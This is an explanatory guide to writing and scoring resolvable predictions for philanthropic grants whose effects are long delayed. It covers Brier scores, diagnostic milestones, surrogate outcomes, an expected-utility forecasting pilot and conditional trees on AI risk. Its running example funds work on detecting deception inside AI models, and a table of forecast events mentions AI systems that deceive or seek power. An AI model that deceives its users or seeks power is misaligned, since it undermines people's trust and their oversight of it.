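# Writing resolvable predictions for grants and programs with long-delayed effects

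## What is a resolvable prediction, and why do long delays make it hard to write one?

A resolvable prediction gives the probability of a claim and specifies who will judge it true or false, by what date, and using what source. Some philanthropic funders record such predictions when they approve a grant and check them later to learn how well they predict a grant's effects. Open Philanthropy, a large American funder since renamed Coefficient Giving, began doing this in early 2016. According to its *Internal Forecasts*, the purpose was to make the expectations behind its decisions explicit and later check how accurate they were.

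One early example comes from AI safety, the study of how to keep AI systems from causing harm. In 2016 Open Philanthropy recommended $5,555,550 over five years for a new Center for Human-Compatible AI at UC Berkeley, led by the computer scientist Stuart Russell. In the grant write-up, the funder put a 50% chance on the center both spending at least $2 million a year two years later and having a reputation in the field that at least one of the funder's technical advisors considered reasonably good (Open Philanthropy, 2016).

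A complete prediction has six parts, and this one has most of them. The claim is that the center will have grown and earned respect. The threshold, which separates true from false, is $2 million a year for spending and "reasonably good" for reputation. The date is two years on, and the probability is 50%. A technical advisor judges the reputation, and the advisor's opinion is also the source, meaning the evidence that decides the matter. The write-up names neither a judge nor a source for the spending, though the university's accounts would presumably be enough. The $2 million threshold was sensible because the grant itself came to about $1.1 million a year, so the center could reach it only by attracting other money. Joining the two conditions with "and" was less sensible, because a verdict of "false" wouldn't show whether the money or the reputation had fallen short.

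### The prediction table

Open Philanthropy later gave these forecasts a standard form. Prieto (2022), in *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?*, describes an optional section in the internal write-up of each grant, where the grant investigator (the staff member who examines and recommends the grant) fills in a small table. Javier Prieto, who worked on forecasting at the funder, also showed a completed version in a set of slides, *How accurate are Open Phil's predictions?* (2022). Its rows concern the Global Priorities Institute (GPI), a research institute at Oxford:

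| With X% confidence | I predict that | By | Score | Comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | GPI will hire at least 2 postdocs | 1 July 2022 | | |
| 60% | GPI will publish at least 3 peer-reviewed papers on population ethics | 1 July 2022 | | |
| 40% | GPI will run a workshop on forecasting existential risk | 1 July 2022 | True | "I'm here!" |

A prediction can be scored True, False or Not Assessed. The table has columns for the probability, the claim and the date, but none for a source or a judge. The investigator writes any threshold into the claim. The investigator who made the prediction usually scores it too, using information from the grantee, either while looking into a renewal of the grant or after the date has passed. A write-up typically contains three to eight predictions. Some concern plain facts, such as a 70% chance that a grantee would have staff in at least two European countries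 besides the UK by January 2018. Others depend on opinion, such as a 75% chance that a trusted expert would judge the grantee's work "very good" after two years.

GiveWell, a charity evaluator that directs money mainly to global health, publishes a similar table with many of its grants. GiveWell's *Forecasting Research Institute* (2025) describes a $200,808 grant to collect expert forecasts on how far water chlorination reduces child deaths. GiveWell put an 80% chance on at least five subject-matter experts being recruited and a 60% chance on at least ten. It put a 40% chance on the experts' pooled estimate differing from its own by at least 20%, and a 20% chance on a difference of at least 50%. A later reader can learn more from a pair of thresholds than from a single one, because the pair shows roughly how large a success or surprise the funder had in mind.

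Open Philanthropy published four reasons for the exercise, taken from an internal document by Luke Muehlhauser, a senior staff member. Checking forecasts may make later ones more accurate and so improve the choice of grants. Numbers also make communication clearer, because "seems likely" could mean 55% or 90%. Written forecasts record what the funder expected of a grantee, which people easily forget. The fourth reason, which matters most for grants with distant effects, is that a funder that cannot estimate its impact precisely, or at all, can still check whether the things it predicted happened about as often as it said they would. Prieto calls this "silver standard" feedback, where the gold standard is knowing the impact itself.

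### Brier score, calibration and discrimination

Once a judge has settled some predictions, the funder can score the probabilities. The usual measure is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability *p* and the result *y*, where *y* is 1 if the claim came true and 0 if it did not:

$$BS = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

Lower is better. A forecaster with perfect foresight scores 0, and one who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25 whatever happens. Suppose an investigator makes three forecasts about a research grant:

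| Claim | Probability | Result | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The team hires two researchers | 80% | True | 0.04 |
| The team publishes a paper | 80% | False | 0.64 |
| An outside laboratory uses the team's tool | 20% | False | 0.04 |

The Brier score is the average of the last column, 0.24. A colleague who gave each claim a one-in-three chance would have scored slightly better, at 0.222, even though her forecasts don't show which claims are more likely to be true.

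The comparison brings out two separate qualities. Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and the frequency with which such claims come true. The colleague's is perfect, since one claim in three did come true; the investigator's is poor, since only half of his 80% claims did. Discrimination is how well forecasts separate what happens from what does not. Here the investigator does better, because his 80% claims came true more often than his 20% claim, while the colleague has no discrimination at all. *The Manokhin Probability Matrix*, a paper on classifiers, warns that the Brier score runs the two qualities together, and *The Manokhin Probability Matrix* (2026) gives the standard way to pull them apart:

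Brier score = miscalibration − discrimination + base-rate uncertainty

Miscalibration is the average, over all forecasts, of the squared difference between the probability the investigator used and the frequency with which claims given that probability came true, here (2 × 0.3² + 1 × 0.2²) / 3 = 0.073. Discrimination is the average squared difference between each of those frequencies and the base rate, which is the overall share of true claims. The base rate here is one third, so discrimination is 0.056. Base-rate uncertainty is the base rate times its complement, 1/3 × 2/3 = 0.222, and depends only on the claims. Miscalibration minus discrimination plus base-rate uncertainty is 0.24 after rounding. Many sources, including *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023), also call discrimination "resolution", which is easily confused with the resolving, or settling, of a question. Three forecasts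 are far too few to judge anybody's calibration.

Because the formula squares the gap, a forecaster gets her best expected score by stating the probability she believes. If she believes a claim has probability *q* and states *p*, her expected score is (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*), which is lowest when *p* equals *q*. Scoring rules with this property are called proper, and they are strictly proper if every other answer gives a worse expected score. *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* (2020) lists the Brier and logarithmic scores as strictly proper. The unsquared gap is not proper, because someone who believes a claim is 60% likely expects a gap of 0.48 if she says 60% and 0.40 if she says 100%, so she gains by exaggerating. Under the Brier score, the same exaggeration raises her expected score from 0.24 to 0.40.

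### What the published scores look like

The fullest public record is still Prieto's study of 2022. By March of that year Open Philanthropy's staff had made 2,850 predictions and scored 743 of them as true or false: 382 true and 361 false. Prieto reports a mean Brier score of 0.217, and Prieto's slides split it as follows:

0.217 = 0.004 (miscalibration) − 0.037 (discrimination) + 0.250 (base-rate uncertainty)

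The stated probabilities were close to the observed frequencies overall, but they separated successes from failures only weakly. Their discrimination was 0.037, and the maximum at this base rate is 0.25. A forecaster would score about the same by sorting claims into two equal groups, one coming true 69% of the time and the other 31%. Even this modest discrimination could help someone choose between grants. Muehlhauser's explanation is that people can become calibrated by reflecting on the limits of their knowledge, but discrimination requires research into the particular case, and most of these forecasts took seconds or minutes.

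Calibration varied across the probability range. Claims that staff put above 90% came true only slightly more than half the time, but there were just eight of them. A reader of the copy that Open Philanthropy posted on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that small errors in several other ranges also pointed towards overconfidence. Prieto replied with a line fitted through the calibration points. Its slope had a 95% confidence interval of 0.772 to 0.996, which narrowly supports the reader, since a well-calibrated forecaster would have a slope of 1. A more serious concern about the whole record is that the people who made the predictions generally scored them as well, and may have read unclear cases in their own favor.

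This funder does not appear to have published any later accuracy figures. When Benjamin Tereick took charge of its forecasting work, he announced in *New Grantmaking Program* (2024) that the internal part would be "less public", with occasional reports modeled on Prieto's study. The practice continues, and Coefficient Giving still describes its grantmakers as often making probabilistic predictions about grants on the page of its Forecasting Fund, which closed in March 2026. Its 2026 update on its effective giving and careers program reports that most grantees in one funding round were meeting or exceeding the original forecasts, but gives no probabilities that an outsider could score.

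GiveWell published a newer comparable review, *Making Predictions about Our Grants* (2024). Of 660 forecasts that its researchers made between 2021 and 2023, 198 had results. Events that GiveWell thought unlikely happened somewhat more often than it had expected, and events that it thought likely happened somewhat less often. In the 10–20% range, for instance, the forecasts averaged 17%, but 25% of the events happened. Open Philanthropy's forecasts showed the same lean towards overconfidence. GiveWell's 2024 review contains no Brier score or measure of discrimination, so the two records can't be compared more closely.

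### The causal chain from activity to impact

A good score on these predictions would be reassuring only to the extent that they concern things that matter, and most of them concern early steps in the causal chain. This is the sequence of steps by which a funder expects its grant to lead to the intended benefit, or impact. The grant pays for an activity, which produces an output such as a paper or a tool. Other people then use the output, their use changes some outcome in the world, and that change brings about the impact.

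The funder hoped the Berkeley center would make it easier for researchers to learn about AI safety, that more of them would then work on it, and that the subject would become an accepted part of machine learning. It worked in this field because of the potential risks from advanced AI. The recorded forecast went no further than spending and reputation. A milestone prediction is about an early step, such as a hire, a paper or a working tool. An uptake prediction is about whether someone outside the project will use or act on its work, and an impact prediction is about the final benefit.

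Two invented grants will serve as running examples. Grant A gives $1 million over two years to a team developing ways to detect deception from a model's internal activity. An AI model produces its answers through a long series of numerical computations, and the team hopes to recognize in those numbers when the model is misleading its user. Grant B gives $500,000 to a policy group that presses for independent audits of AI developers, in which outside examiners would check the developers' safety measures. Their causal chains might run like this:

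| Step | Grant A: detecting deception | Grant B: independent audits |
|---|---|---|
| Activity | The team hires researchers and runs experiments | The group hires analysts and meets legislators |
| Output | A published detector, with test results | A published proposal for audit rules |
| Uptake | An AI developer runs the detector on its own models | A legislature or regulator adopts audit rules |
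| Outcome | The developer catches a deceptive model and corrects it | Auditors find dangerous faults and developers repair them |
| Impact | Deceptive AI systems do less harm | AI systems cause fewer serious accidents |

### Where the difficulties come from

An investigator could write a sound prediction for the top row of that table in a minute. The lower rows are harder, most obviously because of the delay. The harm that grant A is meant to prevent may be ten or twenty years away, but the funder must decide on a renewal after two. An investigator who writes a prediction that resolves in 2045 can't learn from the result in time for the next grant, and may well have left by then. Very few of Open Philanthropy's predictions are about outcomes decades away. Even when the benefit is much nearer, measurements of it tend to come late. When GiveWell supported a program of chlorine dispensers in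 January 2022, it gave a 60% chance that its estimate of the program's cost-effectiveness would reach a certain level by April 2023. GiveWell reports that in April there was not yet enough new data to update the estimate.

Waiting does not reveal the counterfactual, which is what would have happened if the funder had not made the grant. Suppose a legislature adopts audit rules in the third year of grant B. Anyone can check that it did, but no record will show whether it would have done so without this particular group, when other groups and perhaps some developers were pressing for the same thing. Muehlhauser's list of reasons acknowledges that Open Philanthropy might never know whether its grant caused a success. A funder can still write the counterfactual into the claim. When GiveWell (2025) paid $72,000 for professional forecasts of American foreign aid, it gave a 20% chance that they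 would lead it to at least one grantmaking decision different from those it would have made without them. GiveWell is well placed to judge this because it makes the decisions, but it must still imagine what it would have decided without the forecasts. In grant B, the funder would have to imagine what a legislature would have decided.

Both obstacles lead the investigator to favor claims higher in the table, which somebody can check soon and with little effort. "The team will hire two researchers by December" takes one email to settle. "The detector will reduce the harm from deceptive models" has no obvious threshold, source or judge, so it may never enter the table. The Brier score doesn't correct this imbalance, because it weights every claim equally and, as Prieto puts it, the probability of an event is unrelated to its importance. Funders can have the same bias when they choose grants.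 Coefficient Giving's open questions for 2026 include whether it is "being drawn too much toward what's easier to evaluate".

Finally, a measure tends to lose its value once people are rewarded for it, which is known as Goodhart's law. Prieto writes that he is "very scared" of it, since Open Philanthropy's investigators both choose and score their own predictions. A proper scoring rule doesn't solve this problem, because it rewards honesty about a given claim but doesn't stop the forecaster from choosing easy claims. An honest and well-calibrated investigator who predicts only near-certainties at 95% can expect a Brier score of about 0.05, while an equally honest colleague who predicts events with a 50% chance can expect 0.25. The grantee may also game the measure. If the team in grant A knows that its renewal depends on three published papers, it can divide one good paper into three, and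 the prediction will come true even though splitting the paper brings a working detector no closer.

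## Should the prediction be about milestones or about impact?

A funder usually needs both, and it should choose milestones whose results would change its estimate of the impact. Milestone predictions can be resolved soon and with little work, so the funder collects enough results to check its calibration, and it can notice trouble from a missed milestone while it can still help the grantee. But the purpose of the grant is its impact, and a funder could predict hires and papers perfectly for a decade without learning whether deception detectors make AI systems safer. To predict impact, the investigator must also state how much benefit she expects and how likely it is, which she can avoid if she predicts only hires.

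### Diagnostic milestones

A milestone is evidence about impact to the extent that successful grants reach it more often than unsuccessful ones. Suppose an investigator gives grant A, the project to detect deception from a model's internal activity, a 5% chance of having its intended impact. She considers two milestones. The first is that the team hires two researchers and publishes a paper, which she thinks would happen in 90% of the cases where the grant has its impact and 70% of the cases where it doesn't. The second is that an outside laboratory confirms that the detector works on a model the team has never seen, which she thinks would happen in 80% of the cases with impact and 20% of the cases without.

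Bayes' rule turns these figures into a new estimate. With *I* for impact and *M* for reaching the milestone:

$$P(I \mid M) = \frac{P(M \mid I)\,P(I)}{P(M \mid I)\,P(I) + P(M \mid \text{not } I)\,P(\text{not } I)}$$

Of 1,000 such grants, 50 have the impact. The first milestone, the hires and the paper, is reached by 45 of those 50 and by 665 of the other 950, so about 6% of the grants that reach it have the impact (45 / 710). The second milestone, the outside test, is reached by 40 of the 50 and by 190 of the other 950, which raises the share to about 17% (40 / 230).

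| | Hires and a paper | Outside test |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of reaching it, with impact | 90% | 80% |
| Chance of reaching it, without impact | 70% | 20% |
| Estimate of impact if reached | 6.3% | 17.4% |
| Estimate of impact if missed | 1.7% | 1.3% |

A milestone is diagnostic if reaching or missing it substantially changes a reasonable estimate of the final impact. The outside test is diagnostic whether it succeeds or fails. The hires and the paper are useful mainly as warnings, because missing them cuts the estimate by about two thirds while reaching them barely raises it. This is typical of early steps. If a step is necessary for the grant's impact, reaching it divides the estimate by the step's probability. Reaching a necessary step that is 90% likely therefore raises a 5% estimate to only 5.6%, although missing it reduces the estimate to zero.

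The 80% and the 20% are only the investigator's judgment, because no funder has a record of past deception detectors with known effects on the world. Writing them down at least lets a colleague dispute them. If the colleague thinks the outside test would succeed in 60% of the cases without impact, rather than 20%, the estimate after a success falls from 17% to under 7%.

### Surrogate outcomes in medicine and economics

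Medical researchers may need years to learn whether a cancer drug prevents deaths, so they often measure an earlier outcome, such as tumor size. An early outcome used this way is called a surrogate. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) starts from the tumor example and extends the method to economics, where a training program may take decades to show its full effect on earnings.

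A surrogate can stand for the final outcome only if the treatment has no effect on the outcome except through the surrogate. Athey and colleagues express this as a condition of independence: once the surrogates are known, whether a person received the treatment gives no further information about the long-term outcome. In symbols, with *Y* for the outcome, *W* for the treatment and *S* for the surrogates:

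$$Y \perp W \mid S$$

If a drug shrinks tumors but damages the heart, treated patients will die more often than untreated patients with tumors of the same size. The condition therefore fails, and judging the drug by tumor size overstates its benefit.

One surrogate rarely captures every way a treatment affects the outcome, so Athey and colleagues combine several. Researchers estimate how short-term outcomes, such as early earnings and employment, predict the long-term outcome in a group of people for whom both are known. They then use this relationship to predict the long-term outcome for each person in a newer experiment. This prediction is the surrogate index. The difference in the average index between treated and untreated people estimates the long-term effect, provided that the independence condition holds and that the relationship between early and late outcomes is the same in the original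 group and the experiment.

Athey and colleagues tested the method on a randomized experiment in California. The program helped welfare recipients find work, according to the World Bank's Development Impact blog. In the 2019 version of their paper, they report that employment in the first six quarters would have been enough to estimate the program's effect on average employment over nine years. The standard errors, which measure an estimate's statistical uncertainty, were also 35% smaller.

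Grant A would probably fail the independence condition. Suppose the funder uses an AI developer's adoption of the detector as its surrogate. The grant also trains researchers who may do useful work elsewhere, and adoption wouldn't measure that benefit. A developer might also trust a weak detector and drop better checks, and the funder would then count adoption as a success even though it made things worse. The funder also couldn't carry out the first step of the method, because it has no earlier grants whose final effects are known. A health funder is better placed to do so if past trials have followed people long enough.

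A diagnostic milestone has to meet a weaker standard than a surrogate. Very able researchers may pass the outside test and later reduce the harm from deceptive AI, but they might have done both without the grant. Passing the test is still good evidence that the benefit will come, though poor evidence that the grant caused it. To show that the grant caused it, the funder would need something closer to the surrogate condition.

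### The Federation of American Scientists and Metaculus pilot

A funder can also predict a milestone and its impact together. The economists Chiara Franzoni and Paula Stephan proposed that reviewers of science grants estimate expected utility, which is the value of each possible result multiplied by its probability. *Expected Utility Forecasting for Science Funding* (Wu and Dworkin, 2023) turned the proposal into a set of forecasting questions. The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research organization, ran a pilot in fall 2023 with Metaculus, a website that collects and combines forecasts. Alice Wu of the federation published the results in a report.

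According to Wu's *Predicting Progress*, the federation had no grants to award, so it used five short life-science proposals for focused research organizations, which are large non-profit teams that each work on one well-defined research problem. The federation recruited 20 experts to review one proposal each and received 19 complete reviews, three to six per proposal. It asked reviewers to assume that each project would receive $50 million over five years.

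Staff and proposal authors agreed on two milestones for each project, one that the authors felt confident of reaching and one more ambitious. Reviewers answered three questions about each milestone:

- Assuming funding by 2025, will the project reach the milestone before 2031?
- What average scientific impact score will the achievement receive, as judged in 2032?
- What average social impact score will it receive, as judged in 2032?

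They gave one probability for the first question, and a median and the 25th and 75th percentiles for each of the two scores. None of them could see the others' answers until the deadline. Metaculus also opened the resulting 30 questions to its own community, including three of its professional forecasters.

The impact scale runs from 1, "none or negative", to 10, "paradigm-shifting". Each extra point doubles the impact, so an 8 represents four times the impact of a 6. Wu chose this scale because ordinary peer-review scores cluster near the top, while, judging by citations, a few studies have far more influence than the rest. To give reviewers a common reference, the federation asked a few life scientists to score the average R01, a standard American health research grant of $1–2 million. They gave it 5.2 for scientific impact and 3.1 for social impact.

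#### The expected-utility formula

The formula first converts scores into utilities, because scores on a doubling scale can't simply be averaged. The utility of milestone *i* is the average of its scientific and social utilities:

$$u_i = \frac{2^{\text{scientific score}} + 2^{\text{social score}}}{2}$$

In the sequential case, the second milestone includes the first. The project can end with neither milestone, with the first alone, or with both. Let *u*₁ be the utility of the first alone and *U*₂ the utility of the two together. The chance of ending with the first alone is *P*(*m*₁) − *P*(*m*₂), so the total expected utility is:

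$$TEU = u_1\,[P(m_1) - P(m_2)] + U_2\,P(m_2) = u_1 P(m_1) + (U_2 - u_1)\,P(m_2)$$

A project might have a 60% chance of reaching its first milestone and a 30% chance of also reaching its second, with scientific and social scores of 6 each for the first and 8 each for the second. The utilities are 2⁶ = 64 and 2⁸ = 256, so the second milestone adds 192. The expected utility is 64 × 0.6 + 192 × 0.3 = 96, or about 6.6 on the original scale. The 30% chance of reaching both milestones accounts for 76.8 of the 96, so a funder that recorded only the first milestone would miss most of the expected value.

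Two milestones may instead be separate outcomes, each with its own value. Wu's general equation for this case adds up the three ways of achieving something:

$$TEU = u_1 P(m_1 \text{ only}) + u_2 P(m_2 \text{ only}) + (u_1 + u_2)\,P(\text{both})$$

The chance of *m*₁ only is *P*(*m*₁) − *P*(both), and likewise for *m*₂. Substituting these subtracts (*u*₁ + *u*₂) *P*(both), which the last term of the equation adds back. The joint terms cancel and leave:

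$$TEU = u_1 P(m_1) + u_2 P(m_2)$$

The published appendix instead subtracts a further (*u*₁ + *u*₂) *P*(*m*₁) *P*(*m*₂), which does not follow from its own general equation. The published formula can't be right, because it would give a project certain to achieve both outcomes an expected utility of zero. The extra term appears in the PDF and in the web version on the Federation of American Scientists site. It is also in the earlier method paper, where Wu and Dworkin keep the subtracted joint terms but drop the added one between two lines of the derivation. The method paper also has a plus sign in the sequential formula where the later report correctly has a minus.

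With probabilities of 0.6 and 0.3 and separate utilities of 64 and 256, the extra term makes the published formula give 57.6, half the correct total of 115.2. A funder that used the formula would undervalue projects with several independent aims, and the error would be largest for the projects most likely to succeed.

#### What the reviewers predicted

Wu reports the average forecasts for each proposal:

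| Proposal | Relation of milestones | First: probability | First: scientific / social score | Second: probability | Second: scientific / social score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sequential | 80% | 7.83 / 7.35 | 41% | 8.22 / 8.25 |
| 2 | Sequential | 88% | 6.41 / 3.72 | 36% | 8.21 / 7.62 |
| 3 | Sequential | 68% | 7.07 / 6.45 | 34% | 8.20 / 7.50 |
| 4 | Unclear | 72% | 6.58 / 3.92 | 47% | 7.06 / 4.19 |
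| 5 | Independent | 55% | 7.14 / 2.37 | 40% | 6.66 / 2.25 |

Reaching an easy milestone can raise the chance of a later one only slightly. In proposal 2, the first milestone has an 88% chance, and the second has a 36% chance and about five times the utility. If the second requires the first, reaching the first would raise the chance of the second only to 41% (0.36 / 0.88). In proposal 3, the first milestone is harder, and reaching it would raise the chance of the second from 34% to 50%.

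The report gives no total expected utility for any proposal, so readers can't tell whether the extra term affected the pilot's calculations. The correct formula gives about 61 for proposal 5's averages, while the published one gives about 34.

A different problem arose with Proposal 4, where one reviewer scored the second milestone without counting the first. The first milestone was a tool for stimulating and recording the neurons of a small worm, and the second was a model that predicts how those neurons respond. The federation had treated the two as sequential because the model requires the tool. The reviewer gave the model alone a lower scientific score than the tool, so the sequential formula would subtract value for reaching the second milestone. Wu recommends wording each later milestone to include the earlier ones, as in "complete milestone 1 and develop a model".

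Setting aside complaints about the brevity of the proposals, two thirds of reviewers were positive about the exercise or thought it worth pursuing. Several valued having to judge separately whether a project would work and whether it would matter, because they tend to rate work they expect to fail as less important. Reviewers found the social impact question the hardest to interpret, and a few complained that loosely worded milestones left loopholes.

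The pilot shows that experts can fill in such a form without much help. It had no control group and covered only five proposals, so it can't show that the method chooses better grants. There is also no evidence yet on accuracy. One of the impact questions, Metaculus' *What will be the average impact score, as judged in 2032*, is about testing antibodies for 15,000 proteins. It has closed but has no result yet. The milestone questions assume funding by 2025, so the milestone forecasts for any project that wasn't funded by then won't be tested.

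### Conditional trees

The pilot took its milestones from the proposals. The Forecasting Research Institute has instead looked for near-term questions that are informative about a distant one. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg et al., 2024) describes a study that ran from May 2022 to October 2023. Its distant question was whether AI would cause human extinction by 2100, with extinction defined as the world population falling below 5,000.

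The researchers interviewed 21 experts, most of whom worked on AI risk, and three superforecasters, people with an unusually good forecasting record. In each interview, which lasted about an hour, the expert first estimated the probability of extinction. The interviewer then asked for events that were at least 10% likely by a nearer date, often 2030, and would greatly raise that probability. The expert chose the best one, made it more specific and estimated the risk of extinction if it happened. The two repeated this for later dates, often 2050 and 2070. The result is a conditional tree, a diagram whose branches show how the final probability changes as events happen or don't. The links needn't be causal, so a tree can identify diagnostic events without showing that they are surrogates.

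A team of question writers turned the experts' ideas into 75 forecasting questions. Eight superforecasters spent about a minute judging each one, and the researchers used these and other ratings to choose a smaller set for closer study. Superforecasters then rated 13 questions from the interviews and ten popular AI questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold. In the main survey, the researchers asked them to spend about 20 minutes on each question.

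#### Measuring how informative a question is

The study measures value of information, which is how much a forecaster expects the answer to one question to change her belief about another. It takes account of both the size of the change and the chance that it will happen, so an event that would be decisive but is almost impossible scores low. To compare people who start from different probabilities, the researchers express the value as a percentage of its maximum, which is the value of learning the final answer itself. With *c* for the nearer event, *U* for the distant one and *H* for entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty:

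$$\text{Share of maximum} = 1 - \frac{P(c)\,H(U \mid c) + P(\text{not } c)\,H(U \mid \text{not } c)}{H(U)}$$

The entropy of a yes-or-no question with probability *p* is −*p* log *p* − (1 − *p*) log(1 − *p*). For grant A, this is 2.8% for the hires-and-paper milestone and 19.6% for the outside test. The outside test is therefore seven times as informative, even after allowing for the greater chance that the team will miss it.

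These are some of the average ratings in the study. Only four to six experts rated each question.

| Event | By | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI kills over a million people and the response does little | 2050 | 6.34% | Not asked |
| AI systems shut many people out of banking, voting, travel, the internet, jobs or housing | 2030 | 3.55% | 1.26% |
| Developers shut down a costly AI system that seeks power | 2050 | 1.59% | 3.00% |
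| Experts judge extinction-level pathogens feasible and cheap | 2030 | 1.37% | 0.18% |
| Developers or experts conclude, after a costly incident, that a leading AI system was deceptive | 2030 | 0.98% | 0.85% |
| No AI system is both highly capable and demonstrably aligned with human aims | 2070 | 0.37% | 14.71% |
| An AI passes the Turing test in a well-known bet (from a forecasting site) | 2030 | 0.27% | 0.15% |

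Among questions due by 2030, the superforecasters rated those from the interviews as nine times as informative, on average, as the popular ones (*p* = 0.025). For later questions the ratio was eleven, but that result could more easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.10).

The nine-fold figure probably overstates how much the interviews helped. The researchers chose most of the 13 questions because those questions had scored well in the first round, but chose the popular questions for their number of forecasters, so the comparison reflects the selection as well as the interviews. The best 2030 result also came mostly from one superforecaster, who thought it only 0.5% likely that AI systems would shut people out on such a scale, but would have raised the risk of extinction from 0.1% to 10% if they did. The question scored 25% of the maximum for that person and an average of about 0.5% for the other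 seven.

The ratings suggest two difficulties for a funder. First, experts found late events far more informative than early ones. Their best question for 2030 reached 1.26% of the maximum, against 14.71% for the best question for 2070. A funder that must decide about renewal in two years may therefore find no milestone that reveals much about the distant outcome, although a single grant's milestones may be more diagnostic because its effect is a narrower question than the fate of humanity. Second, people disagreed about which events matter. The question about aligned AI ranked first of 13 in the experts' ratings and seventh in the superforecasters'. Two investigators with different views of AI risk could reasonably choose different milestones for the same grant.

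Several events together can be more informative than any one of them. Seven superforecasters considered all 16 combinations of answers to four top questions. They put the risk of extinction at 10.7 times its starting level if all four events happened and at 0.3 times that level if none did.

All of these figures describe what forecasters expect to learn. Nobody has checked whether they will change their minds as predicted, and McCaslin and colleagues suggest surveying them again once the first answers arrive in 2030. The institute has put the distant question and four of the most informative indicators on Metaculus. Conditional forecasts are hard to make, and the superforecasters often gave figures that contradicted each other. An investigator can catch the most common mistake by multiplying two of her estimates. If she gives a milestone a 50% chance, and impact a 20% chance if the grant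 reaches that milestone, her overall estimate of impact must be at least 10% (50% × 20%).

### A mixed set across the causal chain

Few funders could afford two dozen interviews for one grant, and McCaslin and colleagues themselves recommend a shorter process for most uses. An investigator can get some of the benefit by making one prediction at each of several steps in the causal chain and estimating each on the assumption that the step before it has happened. A set for grant A might look like this:

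| Prediction | Chance if the previous step happens | Overall chance | Estimate of impact once it happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milestone: the team publishes a detector with test results within two years | 80% | 80% | 6% |
| Uptake: an AI developer runs it on its own models within four years | 30% | 24% | 20% |
| Impact: a panel judges after ten years that it prevented serious harm | 20% | 4.8% | |

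The chance of impact is 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.2, or 4.8%, close to the investigator's original 5%. If the team publishes its detector on time, the estimate rises only to 6%, which is a weak reason to renew. If a developer adopts it, the estimate rises to 20%. The set of predictions also helps the funder see where a project is failing. If a good detector has no users after four years, the next grant might pay someone to adapt it for developers, since another paper would probably not help.

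Conditional estimates are also easier to act on. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) argues that a decision-maker who knows only that an event has a 20% chance can't judge much about whether a course of action would change that chance. It recommends conditional questions and more forecasting tournaments on intermediate milestones. For grant A, the investigator could estimate the chance of uptake with and without a developer partnership, and the difference would help her decide whether to pay for one.

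One drawback is that the lower rows take more of the investigator's time than the upper row, because they require research into how developers choose their tools. The lower rows also build up a track record slowly. Among twenty grants that each have a 24% chance of uptake, a funder should expect about five successes, too few to distinguish a good forecaster from a lucky one. The three rows are also not independent tests, because a team that never publishes its detector will usually fail at uptake and impact as well.

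The funder should also score each kind of prediction separately. Long shots get low (good) Brier scores, just as near-certainties do, so an investigator could improve a combined average by adding more long shots.

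## How should a prediction be worded so that it can be settled years later?

A prediction should be worded so that someone who never met its author can find the evidence years later and reach a clear verdict. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) describes a search for forecasts of events at least ten years away, which he hoped would show how far Open Philanthropy could rely on its own long-range forecasts. He learned little, partly because many of the forecasts found were too vague to judge and there wasn't enough data to judge others.

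One forecast from 1964 predicted that "reliable" weather forecasts would be in use between 1972 and 1988, but gave no level of accuracy. Another predicted a central data storage facility with "wide access" by 1991. The internet grew steadily from the late 1960s, so the decade in which that forecast came true depends on whether "wide" means thousands, millions or billions of people. A forecast from 1967 was more precise, predicting that the United States would have about 232 million people aged 14 and older by 2000. The researchers Muehlhauser commissioned to check such claims found two sources for this one, but they disagreed substantially, and one counted people only from age 15. Muehlhauser's essay gives examples of how old forecasts fail but doesn't count how many do.

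### Unsettled predictions at two funders

Funders have the same trouble over much shorter periods. In Open Philanthropy's count of March 2022, 1,345 predictions were due and staff had marked just over half of them true or false:

| Status | Number | Share of those due |
|---|---|---|
| True or false | 743 | 55% |
| Not Assessed | 115 | 9% |
| Overdue | 487 | 36% |

Poor wording is only one reason overdue predictions went unscored. Most belonged to active grants, and the funder doesn't ask investigators to score predictions for those grants until they write up a renewal. Staff left the other 115 unassessed for four reasons: the wording was vague or subjective, checking would have taken too long, a condition in the prediction was never met, or the grant never happened. The funder had no figures on how common each reason was. Another 57 predictions had no end date, so nobody could ever mark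 them false.

The gaps also affect the published accuracy scores. Prieto warns that the unscored predictions may not be a random sample. If staff tend to leave the vague ones unscored, the scores measure how well they predict events that are easy to define.

In GiveWell's 2024 review, only 198 of 660 forecasts had results. The review doesn't report how many of the others were due, so this low share doesn't prove that the forecasts were badly drafted. It does identify a recurring fault, which is that some predictions were about analyses GiveWell planned to do itself but hadn't finished when the predictions fell due. The chlorine dispenser forecast was one of these, and its threshold was also unclear. GiveWell predicted that the program would be at least "6x to 8x" as cost-effective as giving people cash, so an estimate of seven times would have met the lower figure but missed the higher one.

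### Drafting rules

#### The claim and the dates

A useful first check is the clairvoyance test. A prediction is too vague if someone who knew every fact about the world, including the future, couldn't tell whether it was true without asking the author what she meant. Prieto quotes a prediction that a project would identify "~100 geographically diverse advocates and groups". A clairvoyant would know how many the project identified and where they were based, but not whether 94 is close enough to 100 or how many countries they must come from to count as diverse.

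People with money at stake also leave terms undefined. Rethink Priorities' *Types of specification problems in forecasting* describes a 2016 bet on whether, by the end of 2021, a restaurant would regularly sell a dish made mainly of cultured animal product for under $100. As the deadline approached, the meanings of "regularly", "sell" and "restaurant" were unclear, and the two bettors needed an arbiter to define them.

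Each prediction should also make a single claim. Another of Prieto's examples gives a 60% chance that a grantee will hire analysts and support staff within three months of receiving the grant, and two or three senior associates and a communications person within six to nine months. If the grantee hires everyone except the communications person, the whole prediction is false. The investigator could have written three predictions instead and learned which hire was difficult.

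That example also counts its deadlines from the day the grant arrives, which a later judge would have to look up. In its template, Open Philanthropy asks for a date rather than "in one year". Metaculus' *Question Approval Checklist*, which the forecasting site's moderators use to review new questions, requires absolute dates because a reader ten years later may struggle to work out what "when this question was written" refers to. For questions that run ten years or more, the checklist also recommends adjusting amounts of money for inflation.

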